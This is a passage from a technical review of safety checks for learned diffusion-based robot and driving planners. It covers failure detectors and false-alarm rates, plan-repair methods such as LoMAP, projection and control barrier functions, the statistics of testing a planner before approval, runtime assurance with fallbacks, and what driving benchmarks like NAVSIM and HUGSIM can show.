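*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to a detector's training and calibration data to prepare it for such changes. This improved detection in simulation and on a real robot, but it restores the guarantee only if the calibration data has the same mixture of changes that the robot will meet.

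A robot's own behaviour can also break exchangeability. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car passing a pedestrian. The car's planner initially assumes that the pedestrian stays within 2 m of a predicted path. Test drives show that 1 m is enough, so the planner reduces the margin and the car drives closer. The pedestrian now reacts to a closer car, but the 1 m figure came from pedestrians reacting to a more distant one. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because a change to the controller causes it.

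Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the guarantee by limiting how much the pedestrian's path y can change when the car's commands change from π to π′:

$$\max_t\|y_t(\pi')-y_t(\pi)\|\le\beta\,\|\pi'-\pi\|$$

If β is 0.5 m for each 1 m/s² and the new commands differ by up to 0.4 m/s², adding 0.2 m to the margin keeps it valid. But β is hard to find for real pedestrians, some of whom may suddenly jump back. Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold during operation. However, according to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one such method, AdaptNC, guarantees only the long-run average error rate, which still allows errors to cluster just after a change.

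Adding a detector to a planner also causes this kind of shift. When the detector rejects plans, the robot takes other routes and reaches states that may be missing from the calibration runs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of a planner's plans are infeasible, and a detector flags 95% of those and 4% of the feasible ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it flags 95 of the 100 infeasible plans and 396 of the 9,900 feasible ones. Only 95 of the 491 flagged plans, or about 19%, are infeasible.

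In general, if π is the share of infeasible plans, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{infeasible}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate}}{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The same detector looks very different depending on π:

| Infeasible plans overall | Infeasible among flagged plans | Infeasible among passed plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |
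| 1% | 19% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 73% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 96% | 5% |

Many tests, like the one in the last row, use equal numbers of good and faulty examples. This makes a detector's alarms seem far more reliable than they would be with a good planner, which produces fewer faulty plans. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58–71% of their detector's alarms are real failures. That figure depends on how often the robot failed in their experiments and would be lower for a more reliable robot.

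Whether 19% is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. If the planner samples another plan, false alarms only use a little computing time, and the share of executed plans that are infeasible falls from 1% to 0.05%. If every alarm stops a car, four out of five stops are unnecessary. False alarms also add up during a run. A robot that replans 384 times would get about 15 at 4% per plan, so conformal methods for whole runs calibrate on the highest score in each run.

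AUROC, the chance that an infeasible plan scores higher than a feasible one, reflects none of this because it doesn't depend on π or on any threshold. If the scores of feasible and infeasible plans follow normal distributions with equal spread, the detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.99. A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch only about 67% of infeasible plans at the same false-alarm rate.

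### A test protocol

1. Get labels from an oracle, meaning a check that the tester trusts more than the detector. For Maze2D, this could be the simulator's one-step residual plus a test of every planned line against the map. Whether the robot reached its goal is a poor substitute, because the controller may have caused the failure or rescued a bad plan.
2. Use natural faults as well as synthetic ones. Natural faults are the infeasible plans that the planner itself produces, including those that its value estimate ranks first. They may be rare. At a rate of 1%, the tester needs 10,000 plans to find about 100, and a measured detection rate of 95% is then uncertain by about four points either way. Synthetic faults help to find the detector's limits. The tester can move one planned position by 1 cm, then 2 cm, then 5 cm, and see when the detector notices.
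3. Fix the threshold, then report misses and false alarms on new plans. Bad plans seem to cluster in certain start-goal pairs, so the new plans should come from other pairs. The results also need a trivial baseline. In one of Rajaprakash and colleagues' real-robot tests, flagging every run scored 0.73 on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The actual detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.58, averaged over nine thresholds.
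4. Repeat the test under new conditions without changing the threshold, and report each condition separately. When Lee and Har moved the objects in one set of simulated tasks, their detector's AUROC was 0.961. When they did the same in another set, it was 0.640.
5. Measure the delay against the last moment at which an alarm could still help. Römer and colleagues report the alarm time as a fraction of the longest allowed run, which doesn't show whether the alarm came before the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues count a detection as early only if it comes no later than the labelled time of failure. Even that may be too late for a car, which needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. With steps of 0.1 s, a check of the first ten steps covers only 20 m of road, so it would first see an obstacle when the car could no longer avoid it by braking.

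A detector can also look accurate merely because failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones. Römer and colleagues found that scores which add up over the whole run detect failures mostly because of this difference in length, and detect them late. Comparing runs of equal length would reveal the problem.

### What SAGE's AUROC measures

To test SAGE's energy, Lu and colleagues shuffled the actions within a short window of a recorded run and left the states unchanged. The energy rose sharply inside the window, with an AUROC of 0.98 for locomotion and the kitchen, 0.99 for Maze2D and 0.94 for AntMaze. In a second test, they swapped actions between recorded transitions and compared SAGE with two simpler models of the dynamics:

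| Domain | Linear model | Ordinary neural network | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 0.883 | 0.927 | 0.980 |
| Maze2D | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.993 |
| Kitchen | 0.834 | 0.646 | 0.987 |
| AntMaze | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.940 |

This is good evidence that SAGE detects actions that don't match the states around them, and that it is much better at this than simple models in the kitchen and AntMaze. But all these faults are synthetic and contain only real states. In use, though, the diffusion model generates the states, and an inverse dynamics model then picks actions to fit them.

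The Maze2D row shows that a model can score well on this test without being able to represent walls. The linear model scores 0.991, but it predicts each change of state as a weighted sum of the ball's position, velocity and acceleration, so it can't represent a wall, which stops the ball in one place and not in another. A plan that rolls the ball through a thin wall at constant speed would match its predictions almost perfectly. The picture from the 500-candidate test suggests that SAGE has learned more about walls than the linear model, but Lu and colleagues did not count the crossings it caught.

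They could do so with the same planner by sampling 500 plans for each of several hundred start-goal pairs, using the map to find the plans that cross a wall within the first ten steps, and counting how many of these SAGE discards. SAGE always discards a fifth of the candidates, so a random score would remove about 20% of the wall-crossing plans.

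## Choosing a repair and knowing what it guarantees

When a check rejects a plan, the simplest response is to sample another. Suppose 30% of the plans for some start and goal cross a wall. If the samples are independent, the chance that five in a row all cross a wall is about 0.2%. If the robot waits whenever every sample fails, it never executes a plan that crosses a wall on the map. Some published repairs can't guarantee that. But resampling stops working when nearly every sample is bad, as happens with dynamics, which almost every state plan violates at least slightly. The planner then needs a repair, a method that changes the plan.

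Repairs that use only the log can make bad plans rarer. A repair that uses a simulator can make every transition possible in that simulator, and if it also has a description of the obstacles, it can try to keep the motion safe. Each step gives a stronger guarantee, but the guarantees hold only if the simulator and the description are accurate.

### Steering towards a small restoration gap

The restoration gap, which measures how far a plan moves when the model noises and restores it, can steer sampling as well as detect faults. At every denoising step, Lee and colleagues shift the plan in the direction

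$$\nabla J(\tau)-\beta\,\nabla G(\tau)-\lambda\,\nabla\|\nabla M(\tau)\|$$

J is the return network and G is the network that predicts the gap. M is G's attribution map, which marks the entries responsible for a large predicted gap. The last term is a regulariser that penalises sharp differences between neighbouring entries of the map, because guidance can exploit errors in G just as it can in J. Without the regulariser, the return in the large maze fell as the planning budget grew, and every positive λ the researchers tried did better than λ = 0.

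| Task | Diffuser | Gap guidance | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, large | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Maze2D, medium | 129.8 | 131.8 | 132.1 |
| Multi2D, large | 141.2 | 148.3 | 150.9 |
| Locomotion, average of nine logs | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| Free block stacking | 53.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Stacking in a given order | 44.3 | 53.0 | 56.7 |

Three of the nine locomotion logs account for nearly all of the rise from 75.3 to 81.2. Lee and Choi's later paper on manifold projection reports an average of 77.5 for plain Diffuser on the same logs, although both papers cite the same table in the original Diffuser paper. With 77.5 as the baseline, the gain from gap guidance is 3.7 points instead of 5.9.

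Other measures of plan quality also helped slightly when used for guidance. In the large maze, guidance with the rarity score reached 126.9, with a discriminator 127.0, and with the realism score 128.9.

None of these figures measures feasibility. Lee and Choi counted wall crossings and found that gap guidance removed only some of the bad plans. It also drew the remaining plans into a narrower range of routes, which fits the gap's bias against rare routes. If the common route is later blocked, the planner may have trouble finding the rarer one.

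Gap guidance offers no guarantee for any single plan. It returns a plan whether or not the gap ended up small, so the user has to check the result.

### Projecting onto neighbouring recorded plans

Lee and Choi call their method LoMAP, for local manifold approximation and projection. It needs no training, but the program must have the log available while it plans. After a guided denoising step, it does the following:

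1. The network estimates the clean plan behind the current noised one.
2. The program finds the 5, 10 or 20 recorded plans most similar to this estimate and adds noise to them to match the current level.
3. Principal component analysis finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation among these neighbours. They form the columns of a matrix U.
4. The program replaces τ with UUᵀτ, which keeps the part of the plan that lies along those directions and deletes the rest.

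An approximate search index makes the lookup fast. Lee and Choi found that projecting only during the middle and late denoising steps saved computation and could improve the results.

The method assumes that the feasible plans near any given plan lie close to a flat, low-dimensional surface. But a flat surface also contains the averages of the points on it. Suppose two neighbours pass a rock on opposite sides, with the same forward positions x_t and sideways positions b_t and −b_t. The subspace through them contains every plan of the form

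$$(u\,x_t,\; v\,b_t)$$

Setting u = 1 and v = 1 or −1 gives the two recorded routes, while v = 0 gives a route straight through the rock. The projection leaves all three unchanged. It would also leave unchanged a plan with u = 0.5, which covers half the distance.

LoMAP depends on the neighbours all taking the same route. If they all pass an obstacle on the left and differ only in how wide they swing, their averages also pass on the left, and the projection can pull a stray plan back to that side. A plan that blends two routes is likely to have neighbours on both, so LoMAP may be weakest on such plans. For a legged robot, averaging neighbours can also produce a plan that violates the robot's dynamics.

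Projection also removes too much noise. Lee and Choi start from a theoretical result that noised plans spread over nearly all dimensions, but they then project the plans onto at most 20. Their large-maze plans have 256 steps, or 1,536 numbers, so projecting one onto ten directions removes more than 99% of the squared length of its own noise. The neighbours add their own noise, but averaging ten of them equally shrinks it to about a third of the proper size. The network then receives a much cleaner plan than it expects at that noise level. This should matter less late in denoising, which may be one reason late projection worked better.

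Even so, LoMAP clearly reduced wall crossings. Lee and Choi compared artifact ratios, the share of start-goal pairs with at least one plan through a wall, for several methods in the large maze:

| Method | 10 plans per pair | 20 plans | 30 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Guidance away from the walls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Subgoals from a separate learned policy | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
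| Goal guidance with extra random sampling steps | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| LoMAP | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

More than a third of the pairs still had a plan through a wall. The ratio barely rises as the number of plans increases from 10 to 30, which suggests that LoMAP removes most of the occasional faults but leaves a group of pairs where bad plans are common. Guidance away from the walls did worst of the four repairs, even though it was the only one with a map. Lee and Choi approximated the walls by spheres, and they suggest that gradients work poorly with obstacles of this shape.

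On the nine locomotion logs, LoMAP reduced the squared one-step residual by 8% to 39%, so the plans were still far from feasible. Lee and Choi also report higher realism scores, but this is weak evidence, because plans score higher the closer they are to recorded ones, and LoMAP is designed to bring them closer.

An older method, *Cold Diffusion on the Replay Buffer* (2023), ties plans more strictly to the log by planning through states the robot has already visited. In the garden example, no planned state could lie inside the rock, but the line between two visited states could still cross it. The planner also couldn't use a patch of open lawn that nobody had walked on.

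### Projecting onto what the robot can reach

With a simulator, a program can repair the transitions directly. Bouvier and colleagues start from the plan's first state and approximate what the robot can reach in one step by blending the outcomes of extreme motor commands, much as in their feasibility check. They replace the next planned state with the nearest point in this set and continue from there. The cart's plan jumps from 0.10 m to 0.35 m, which is impossible in one step, so this repair would change the second position to 0.20 m.

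The blends are not always reachable. During one step, a hopper's foot may hit the ground under one command and miss it under another, and a state halfway between the two outcomes may be impossible. The projection therefore brings plans close to feasibility but doesn't guarantee it. For walker plans with states and actions, it cut the average one-step error from 0.31 to 0.0005. For the half-cheetah, it cut the cumulative error over the whole plan only from 4.6 to 2.0.

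Simulating the planned actions and discarding the planned states gives an exact guarantee, because every transition then comes from the simulator. Bouvier and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which a small network first adjusts each action to bring the simulated state closer to the planned one. They executed the resulting actions open-loop and measured survival rates:

| Repair | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Quadcopter |
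|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 58% | 87% | 65% |
| Nearest blend of extreme outcomes | 67% | 84% | 94% | 66% |
| Simulate the planned actions | 13% | 82% | 97% | 76% |
| Adjust the actions, then simulate | 72% | 86% | 100% | 87% |

The hopper's 13% shows that a feasible plan can still fail at the task. Those plans had no dynamics error, but in most of them the hopper fell over.

The timing of the projection also matters, because a very noisy plan is almost random and projecting it onto the reachable set gives the model little information. When Bouvier and colleagues projected at every noise level, the hopper's survival rate was 27%, compared with 65% when they projected only at low noise. In a slalom test, no quadcopter plan projected from the start got past the obstacles, but about 80% did with later projection. Projecting during training as well brought no clear benefit.

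They also tested the repair with adjusted actions on a real quadruped, which had to walk 3 m open-loop within a corridor 1 m wide. It succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with the repaired model and 10 of 30 with the unrepaired one. Each model supplied only three plans, and the robot ran each one ten times, so the result is stronger evidence about those six plans than about the models in general.

Chen and Paternain use a simpler projection for their quadrotor. They draw 250 random commands, simulate each for one step and keep the resulting state closest to the planned one. Their planner scores random trajectories with a hand-written cost function and uses these scores to decide how to denoise, instead of learning from recordings.

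The paper reports both zero dynamics error and zero distance to the goal, which are hard to reconcile. The program sets the last state to the goal, but the projection, as described, stops one state earlier. The final transition could be a jump, because 250 random commands would almost never land the quadrotor exactly on the goal.

The planner also only penalizes collisions rather than ruling them out, and 22% of its plans collided. That was still the lowest collision rate in the comparison, where a planner that generates only actions had 32% and a standard nonlinear solver had 47%. Planning took 18 seconds on average for a five-second flight, partly because the projections have to run one after another.

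Both methods guarantee at most that the sample is feasible in the simulator. They always return a nearest state, even if it is far from the planned one, so they give no warning when no feasible trajectory follows the plan. The repaired path may also cross a wall that the original avoided, so the collision check has to come after the repair.

If the simulator is wrong, the repaired plan is wrong too, even though its one-step residual in that simulator is zero. For example, if the simulator allows the cart to accelerate at 2 m/s² but the real motor can reach only 1.5 m/s², a plan with ten steps at full power leaves the cart 0.5 m/s too slow and about 0.2 m behind.

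### Keeping the motion inside a safe set

A control barrier function is a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, together with a rule about how fast it may fall. In discrete time, a common form of the rule is

$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

With γ = 0.1, each step may use at most a tenth of the remaining margin. A robot with a margin of 10 m must keep at least 9 m after one step and 8.1 m after two, so the margin never becomes negative.

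The guarantee holds only if there is always a permitted command that satisfies the inequality. Suppose a car can brake at no more than 6 m/s², and h is its distance to an obstacle. At 20 m/s with steps of 0.1 s, the car satisfies the inequality without braking until it is 20 m away. The inequality then requires it to brake at about 20 m/s². A better choice for h is the distance minus the stopping distance, d − v²/12. Full braking keeps this margin constant, so the car can always satisfy the inequality. The safe set is then the car's viability kernel.

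SafeDiffuser applies a barrier condition during denoising. According to *PC-Diffuser*, the condition holds between denoising steps, not between moments of the motion. Every planned state can therefore be safe even if the transitions between states are impossible, so the guarantee covers the sampled plan but not its execution. Denoising can also get stuck where any further change would break the condition. SafeDiffuser has three variants meant to prevent this, but in one driving example even the relaxed variant produced a path that no car could follow.

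PC-Diffuser applies the condition to the motion instead:

1. The network estimates the clean plan.
2. A feedback controller drives a simple model of the car along it.
3. At each time step, the program keeps the controller's steering and picks the speed closest to the intended one that satisfies the barrier condition for nearby vehicles. Here h is the distance between two line segments, one along the length of each vehicle, minus a margin.
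4. The program adds noise to the corrected motion and continues denoising.

Changing only the speed keeps the car close to the planned path. A filter that can also change the steering might swerve into the next lane to avoid a collision.

The paper's theorem guarantees safety only if the car can brake without limit and the obstacles are stationary. The proof says a suitable speed always exists because the car can choose a speed of zero, but stopping from 20 m/s within one 0.1 s step would take a deceleration of 200 m/s². The formula for the change in distance also leaves out the other vehicle's motion. If another car approaches at 10 m/s, the gap closes by 1 m per step even when the planner's car stands still.

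In practice, the solver can also violate the constraint and incur a penalty, so it returns a motion even when no safe one exists. A user who needs a guarantee should log each violation and treat it as an alarm.

The test results are still strong. The researchers took the 68 scenarios from nuPlan's Val14 set where the base planner collided, about 7% of the set, and tried several repairs on them.

| Method | Collisions | Driving score (0–1) |
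|---|---|---|
| Base planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Guidance away from other vehicles | 74% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, three variants | 79–89% | 0.07–0.15 |
| Model predictive control with a barrier | 79% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser without the vehicle model | 21% | 0.30 |
| PC-Diffuser, corrected only at the end | 17% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10% | 0.59 |

Because the base planner failed in all of these scenarios, almost any change to it could look good here. The full Val14 set is a fairer test, and the score there rose from 0.83 to 0.88. If 7% of the scenarios went from 0 to 0.59, that alone would add 0.04 to the overall score, so the repair seems to have done little harm elsewhere. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to simulated traffic that sometimes closes in on the car from all sides.

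Correcting every denoising step makes planning take five times as long as with the base planner, which reduces the rate to two plans per second. At that rate, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 m between plans. Correcting only the final plan makes planning take 1.5 times as long and still prevents most of the collisions.

*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) plans the motion of a robot arm among fixed and moving obstacles. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which searches for the best commands over a short horizon subject to the dynamics and the constraints. At each denoising step, one gradient pushes the sample away from obstacles and another pushes it towards the goal. MPC then turns the sample into a trajectory that satisfies the constraints, and denoising continues from that trajectory.

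The guidance is meant to help the optimiser. An earlier planner gave the optimiser unguided samples, and Sayar and colleagues point out that a poor sample can leave it without a feasible solution when its allotted iterations run out. They report better safety and success rates than earlier methods in simulation, and also ran their planner on a real arm.

When the optimiser succeeds, the planned motion satisfies the constraints under the model. A better starting point makes success more likely but can't create a solution where none exists, for example when the arm is already moving too fast to avoid an obstacle. The barrier condition applies only at the sampled moments, so the arm could still hit something between them.

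Model errors reduce the real margin of any barrier. If the model can overestimate the next value of h by up to δ, the inequality guarantees only that h stays above −δ/γ. With δ = 1 cm and γ = 0.1, the robot could end up 10 cm inside the forbidden region. Adding δ to the right-hand side restores the guarantee, provided that a permitted command can still satisfy the stricter inequality.

If no command can do this, the system needs a backup. *PC-Diffuser* mentions planners that predict collisions and switch to a backup manoeuvre, often emergency braking, but warns that this can be dangerous in dense traffic.

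### What the returns can and cannot compare

Many of these methods have scores on the large Maze2D maze, which makes it tempting to rank them.

| Planner | Return |
|---|---|
| Diffuser | 123.5 |
| Diffuser with gap guidance | 135.4 |
| Diffuser with gap guidance and the regulariser | 143.9 |
| Diffuser with LoMAP | 151.9 |
| Diffusion Veteran, which ranks candidates | 197.4 |
| Diffusion Veteran with SAGE | 200.6 |

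The last two scores come from Lu and colleagues' tests of SAGE, the detector that compares a plan's first steps with a learned dynamics model. Their table also lists gap guidance at 148.3, 130.0 and 128.3 in the large, medium and U-shaped mazes, but these are its Multi2D scores. Its Maze2D scores in the original paper are 135.4, 131.8 and 108.8.

The large jump in the table comes with the switch from Diffuser, which plans only once here, to a planner that replans constantly and ranks its candidates. RDM, which also replans, scores 185.3, well above any repaired version of Diffuser. SAGE's gain of 3.2 points is smaller than the difference between two published scores for Diffusion Veteran, 197.4 and 203.6.

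Even the comparison between LoMAP and gap guidance is uncertain. Lee and Choi tested LoMAP with 256-step plans, whereas Lee and colleagues tested gap guidance with 384-step plans. A shorter plan has to reach the goal sooner, which raises the return, so part of LoMAP's lead could come from its shorter horizon. A fair comparison would apply each repair to the same planner with the same horizon and controller, then check the plans with the same map and simulator.

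### Matching the repair to the fault

If the main fault is wall crossing and a map is available, checking and resampling is a sensible first choice. If the transitions are impossible, the planner needs a simulator-based repair, followed by a collision check. Guidance and LoMAP are most useful when only logged data is available, or for producing better candidates for a stricter check.

| Repair | Required knowledge | Guarantee | Remaining failure |
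|---|---|---|---|
| Map check and resampling | A current map | No executed plan crosses a mapped wall | No sample is clear, or the map is wrong |
| Restoration gap guidance | The log and 500,000 generated plans | None | The model restores its own faults, and rare routes disappear |
| LoMAP | The log, also during planning | None | Averages of routes on either side of an obstacle |
| Planning through recorded states | The log | The robot has visited every planned state | Impossible transitions between those states |
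| Projection onto blends of extreme outcomes | A simulator | Transitions are close to possible | Contact with the ground, and collisions |
| Simulating the planned or adjusted actions | A simulator | Every transition is possible in the simulator | Falls, collisions and simulator errors |
| Chen and Paternain's sampled projection | Equations of motion and a cost | Every projected transition is possible under the equations | Collisions, and possibly the last transition |
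| SafeDiffuser | A formula for the safe region | The planned states are safe | The robot can't follow the plan |
| PC-Diffuser | A vehicle model and predicted traffic | The simulated motion avoids stationary obstacles if the car can change speed at once | Limited brakes, moving traffic and wrong predictions |
| D-SafeMPC | A model of the arm and the obstacles | The planned motion is safe at each sampled moment if the optimiser succeeds | No solution, collisions between samples and model errors |

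## Deciding whether a learned planner may control something where failure is costly

Suppose a developer has checked 1,000 plans from a learned planner and every one was feasible. If the true share of infeasible plans were p, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% at

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.3\%$$

so the test gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%, provided that the 1,000 plans are independent. A planner that samples ten plans a second produces 36,000 an hour, and at 0.3% up to about 108 of those could be infeasible.

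When the target failure rate is small, the number of tests needed without a failure is roughly 3 divided by that rate. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 divided by the rate.

| Upper bound wanted | Clean tests needed | Tests needed if one fails | Infeasible plans still possible at ten plans a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 36 an hour |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | One every 2.8 hours |
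| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | One every 28 hours |

A planner also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate has to be about one in 28 million.

The count applies only to the version of the planner that was tested. Retraining the network, changing the guidance scale, or changing the number of denoising steps alters which plans it samples, so the old tests no longer bound its failure rate.

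### Plans from one run are not independent tests

At ten plans a second, a planner produces three million plans in only 83 hours of driving, but consecutive plans start a tenth of a second apart, on the same street, in the same weather and with the same obstacles. If the planner copes with one of these situations, it will probably cope with the next, so the second plan adds little evidence.

The cautious approach is to count runs rather than plans. If the 1,000 clean plans came from ten independent runs, the upper bound on the share of runs with at least one infeasible plan is 26%. The tester can't justify a lower figure from the plans themselves, because a test without failures contains no information about how strongly failures cluster.

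Public driving benchmarks have the same problem. HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator built from recorded drives, has 345 training-split scenarios, but they come from only 49 groups of physical scenes (*DriveTTO*, 2026). If a planner completed all 345 without an infeasible plan, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 0.9% on the share of scenarios with a failure. Counting groups instead gives an upper bound of 5.9% on the share of groups with a failure. *DriveTTO* therefore computes its error margins by resampling whole groups, and does the same with the 44 recordings behind another benchmark, NAVSIM.

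*DriveTTO* also reports that its developers chose their configuration using the evaluation data, so its margins don't include the uncertainty from that choice. The final tests for approval should use scenes that nobody used for tuning. They should also cover the conditions in which the system will operate, because tests on dry roads, even with unused scenes, can't put a limit on failures in snow.

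### From infeasible plans to harm per hour

An infeasible plan does no harm by itself. If the 108 infeasible plans in an hour are scattered, the planner replaces each after a tenth of a second, when a car at 20 m/s has moved 2 m. If they all come in a row, the car follows bad plans for 11 seconds and 216 m. The useful unit is therefore an episode, meaning an unbroken stretch of infeasible plans:

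$$\text{harm per hour}=\text{episodes per hour}\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{episode})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{missed})$$

If the planner has one failure episode every 100 hours, the checker misses 5% of these episodes, and a tenth of the missed episodes cause harm, the rate is one harmful event per 20,000 hours. The 5% miss rate has to be measured in situations where this planner actually fails. If the planner mostly fails in fog, and the checker misses half of the episodes in fog, the rate is closer to one harmful event per 2,000 hours.

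Executing a feasible plan can still injure someone, and this risk adds to the risk from infeasible plans. Testing for harm directly covers both, but takes far longer. If no harmful event occurs in T hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T per hour, so a bound of one per million hours requires three million hours without a harmful event. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 3.4 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

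### Putting a checker and a fallback around the planner

Runtime assurance is a way to limit the damage an unproven controller can do. The learned planner proposes a plan, and an independent checker predicts what could happen if the vehicle follows it. A fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, can bring the vehicle to a safe state. A switching rule determines whether the planner or the fallback has control.

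For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback can be full braking. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking deceleration. Let Δ be the longest time that can pass before the brakes could act on the next decision. If the plan keeps the speed constant during that time, the rule accepts it when

$$d-v\Delta-\frac{v^2}{2b}\ \ge\ 0$$

At 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and Δ = 0.5 s, the car needs 43.3 m to stop. If less is available, the fallback brakes.

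Suppose the car can stop safely now. The rule accepts a plan only if the car will still be able to stop safely at the next decision, and otherwise the car stops at once. The car can therefore always stop safely, whatever the planner samples. The planner's error rate affects how often the car brakes, but not this guarantee. This is a large advantage over testing, because the developer can retrain the planner without losing the guarantee.

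The system also needs a rule for handing control back to the planner. If it does so as soon as the inequality holds again, control may switch back and forth several times a second. Requiring a few extra metres before the handover avoids this.

*PC-Diffuser* names two systems of this kind, PACS and RAIL. Both predict collisions by reachability analysis, which calculates the states that could follow from the current one. The barrier-function filters in the previous section adjust the plan's motion instead of replacing the plan.

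### How runtime assurance fails

The delay Δ has to include sensing, computing and the brakes' response, or the alarm comes too late. If engineers allow for 0.1 s and the real delay is 0.6 s, the car starts braking 10 m too late and hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s, even though the rule itself is correct.

**There is no safe fallback from the present state.** Stopping is a poor choice on a level crossing, in dense traffic or with a lorry following closely. Emergency braking may also be frequent. ExecDiffuser fell back on braking in 0.68% of decisions, which at ten decisions a second would be 245 times an hour, though many would probably be consecutive. A fallback that runs this often needs as much scrutiny as the planner.

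A checker can miss many more of a planner's failures when both rely on the same perception model. Suppose the planner fails in one of 10,000 scenes and the checker misses 1% of failures. If the two are independent, a failure goes undetected in one scene in a million. But if a fifth of the planner's failures come from an object that a shared camera network didn't detect, the checker misses all of those, and a failure goes undetected in about one scene in 48,000. Writing the checker as separate code doesn't help if both programs receive the same incorrect data about the road.

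The fallback can also fail if its assumptions are wrong, for example about braking on a wet road. An approver should ask how the engineers determined b and Δ, and whether they tested the whole chain by feeding deliberately bad plans to the real vehicle on a closed track.

### How driving planners choose and follow a plan

Many driving planners generate several candidate trajectories, choose one with a learned scorer and pass it to a tracking controller. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes one such planner, DrivoR. It generates candidates with a transformer in one pass instead of by diffusion, but chooses among them in the same way. A network compresses the images from four cameras into 64 tokens. One decoder turns these tokens into candidate trajectories, and a second predicts six sub-scores for each candidate, on criteria such as collisions, comfort and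 progress. The car follows the candidate with the highest combined score.

Kirby and colleagues keep the scorer partly separate from the generator. The generator passes it only finished trajectories, and training the scorer can't alter the trajectory decoder. However, the scoring and trajectory decoders read the same 64 tokens. If those tokens omit a pedestrian, the generator may plan a path through them and the scorer can't detect the error. The scorer is therefore useful for selecting trajectories but can't serve as the independent checker.

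The user can also change the weights of the sub-scores without retraining, for instance to favour progress over comfort, so an approval would have to specify these weights as well as the network.

The tracking controller matters just as much, as Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) show in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*. They found that 44% of the waypoints from VaVAM, a flow-matching planner, broke a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning, mostly in the middle of the plan. Their repair, ECO, keeps the car's past positions and the plan's last waypoint fixed and smooths everything between them. It removed nearly all the violations and changed the plans' average distance from the human route by only 3 cm. On 34 HUGSIM scenes, the closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6.

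HUGSIM's overall score multiplies route completion by a safety and comfort score, in which comfort has a weight of 2 and time to collision a weight of 5. On the full set of 185 scenes, ECO raised VaVAM's comfort from 14 to 97 and its time-to-collision score from 38 to 46. Even after weighting, the comfort gain contributed about four times as much as the time-to-collision gain. VaVAM's no-collision score rose only from 52 to 54. For another planner, LTF, the no-collision score fell from 44 to 38 although the overall score went up, so a planner can become more feasible and score higher while colliding more often.

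Zhang and colleagues also tested VaVAM in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator whose score has no comfort term:

| Controller | Score without / with ECO | At-fault collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear predictive | 11.0 / 24.5 | 18.0% / 15.2% | 28.0% / 29.7% |
| Linear predictive | 32.8 / 39.2 | 16.8% / 12.9% | 15.0% / 16.8% |

Changing the controller improved the score more than repairing the plans did. Test results for a planner with one controller are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another, and an approval should cover the planner and controller together. ECO does not account for other road users, and Zhang and colleagues write that a separate safety layer may still be necessary.

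### What each kind of driving test can show

The main types of test differ in what happens after the planner has produced its first plan.

| Test | After the first plan | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop comparison with a human driver | Nothing; the tester measures the distance between the two paths | Whether the car can follow the plan, and what it would hit |
| NAVSIM, first version | A simulation follows the plan for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements | Replanning, and reactions to the car |
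| NAVSIM, second version | The planner also faces synthetic scenes that depend on its first plan | Continuous interaction |
| Closed-loop simulation | The car moves, the planner sees the result and plans again | Differences between the simulator and the road |
| Track and road tests | The real car moves | Most rare situations |

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics, since the planner gets no feedback. Its score for a scene is

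$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. DrivoR scores 93.7, close to the human drivers' 94.8. In closed-loop HUGSIM it scores 35.7 and completes half of the route on average. The two scores have different formulas, and some HUGSIM traffic deliberately tries to collide with the car, so their difference doesn't measure a loss of ability. It does show that a near-human NAVSIM score is weak evidence about a whole drive.

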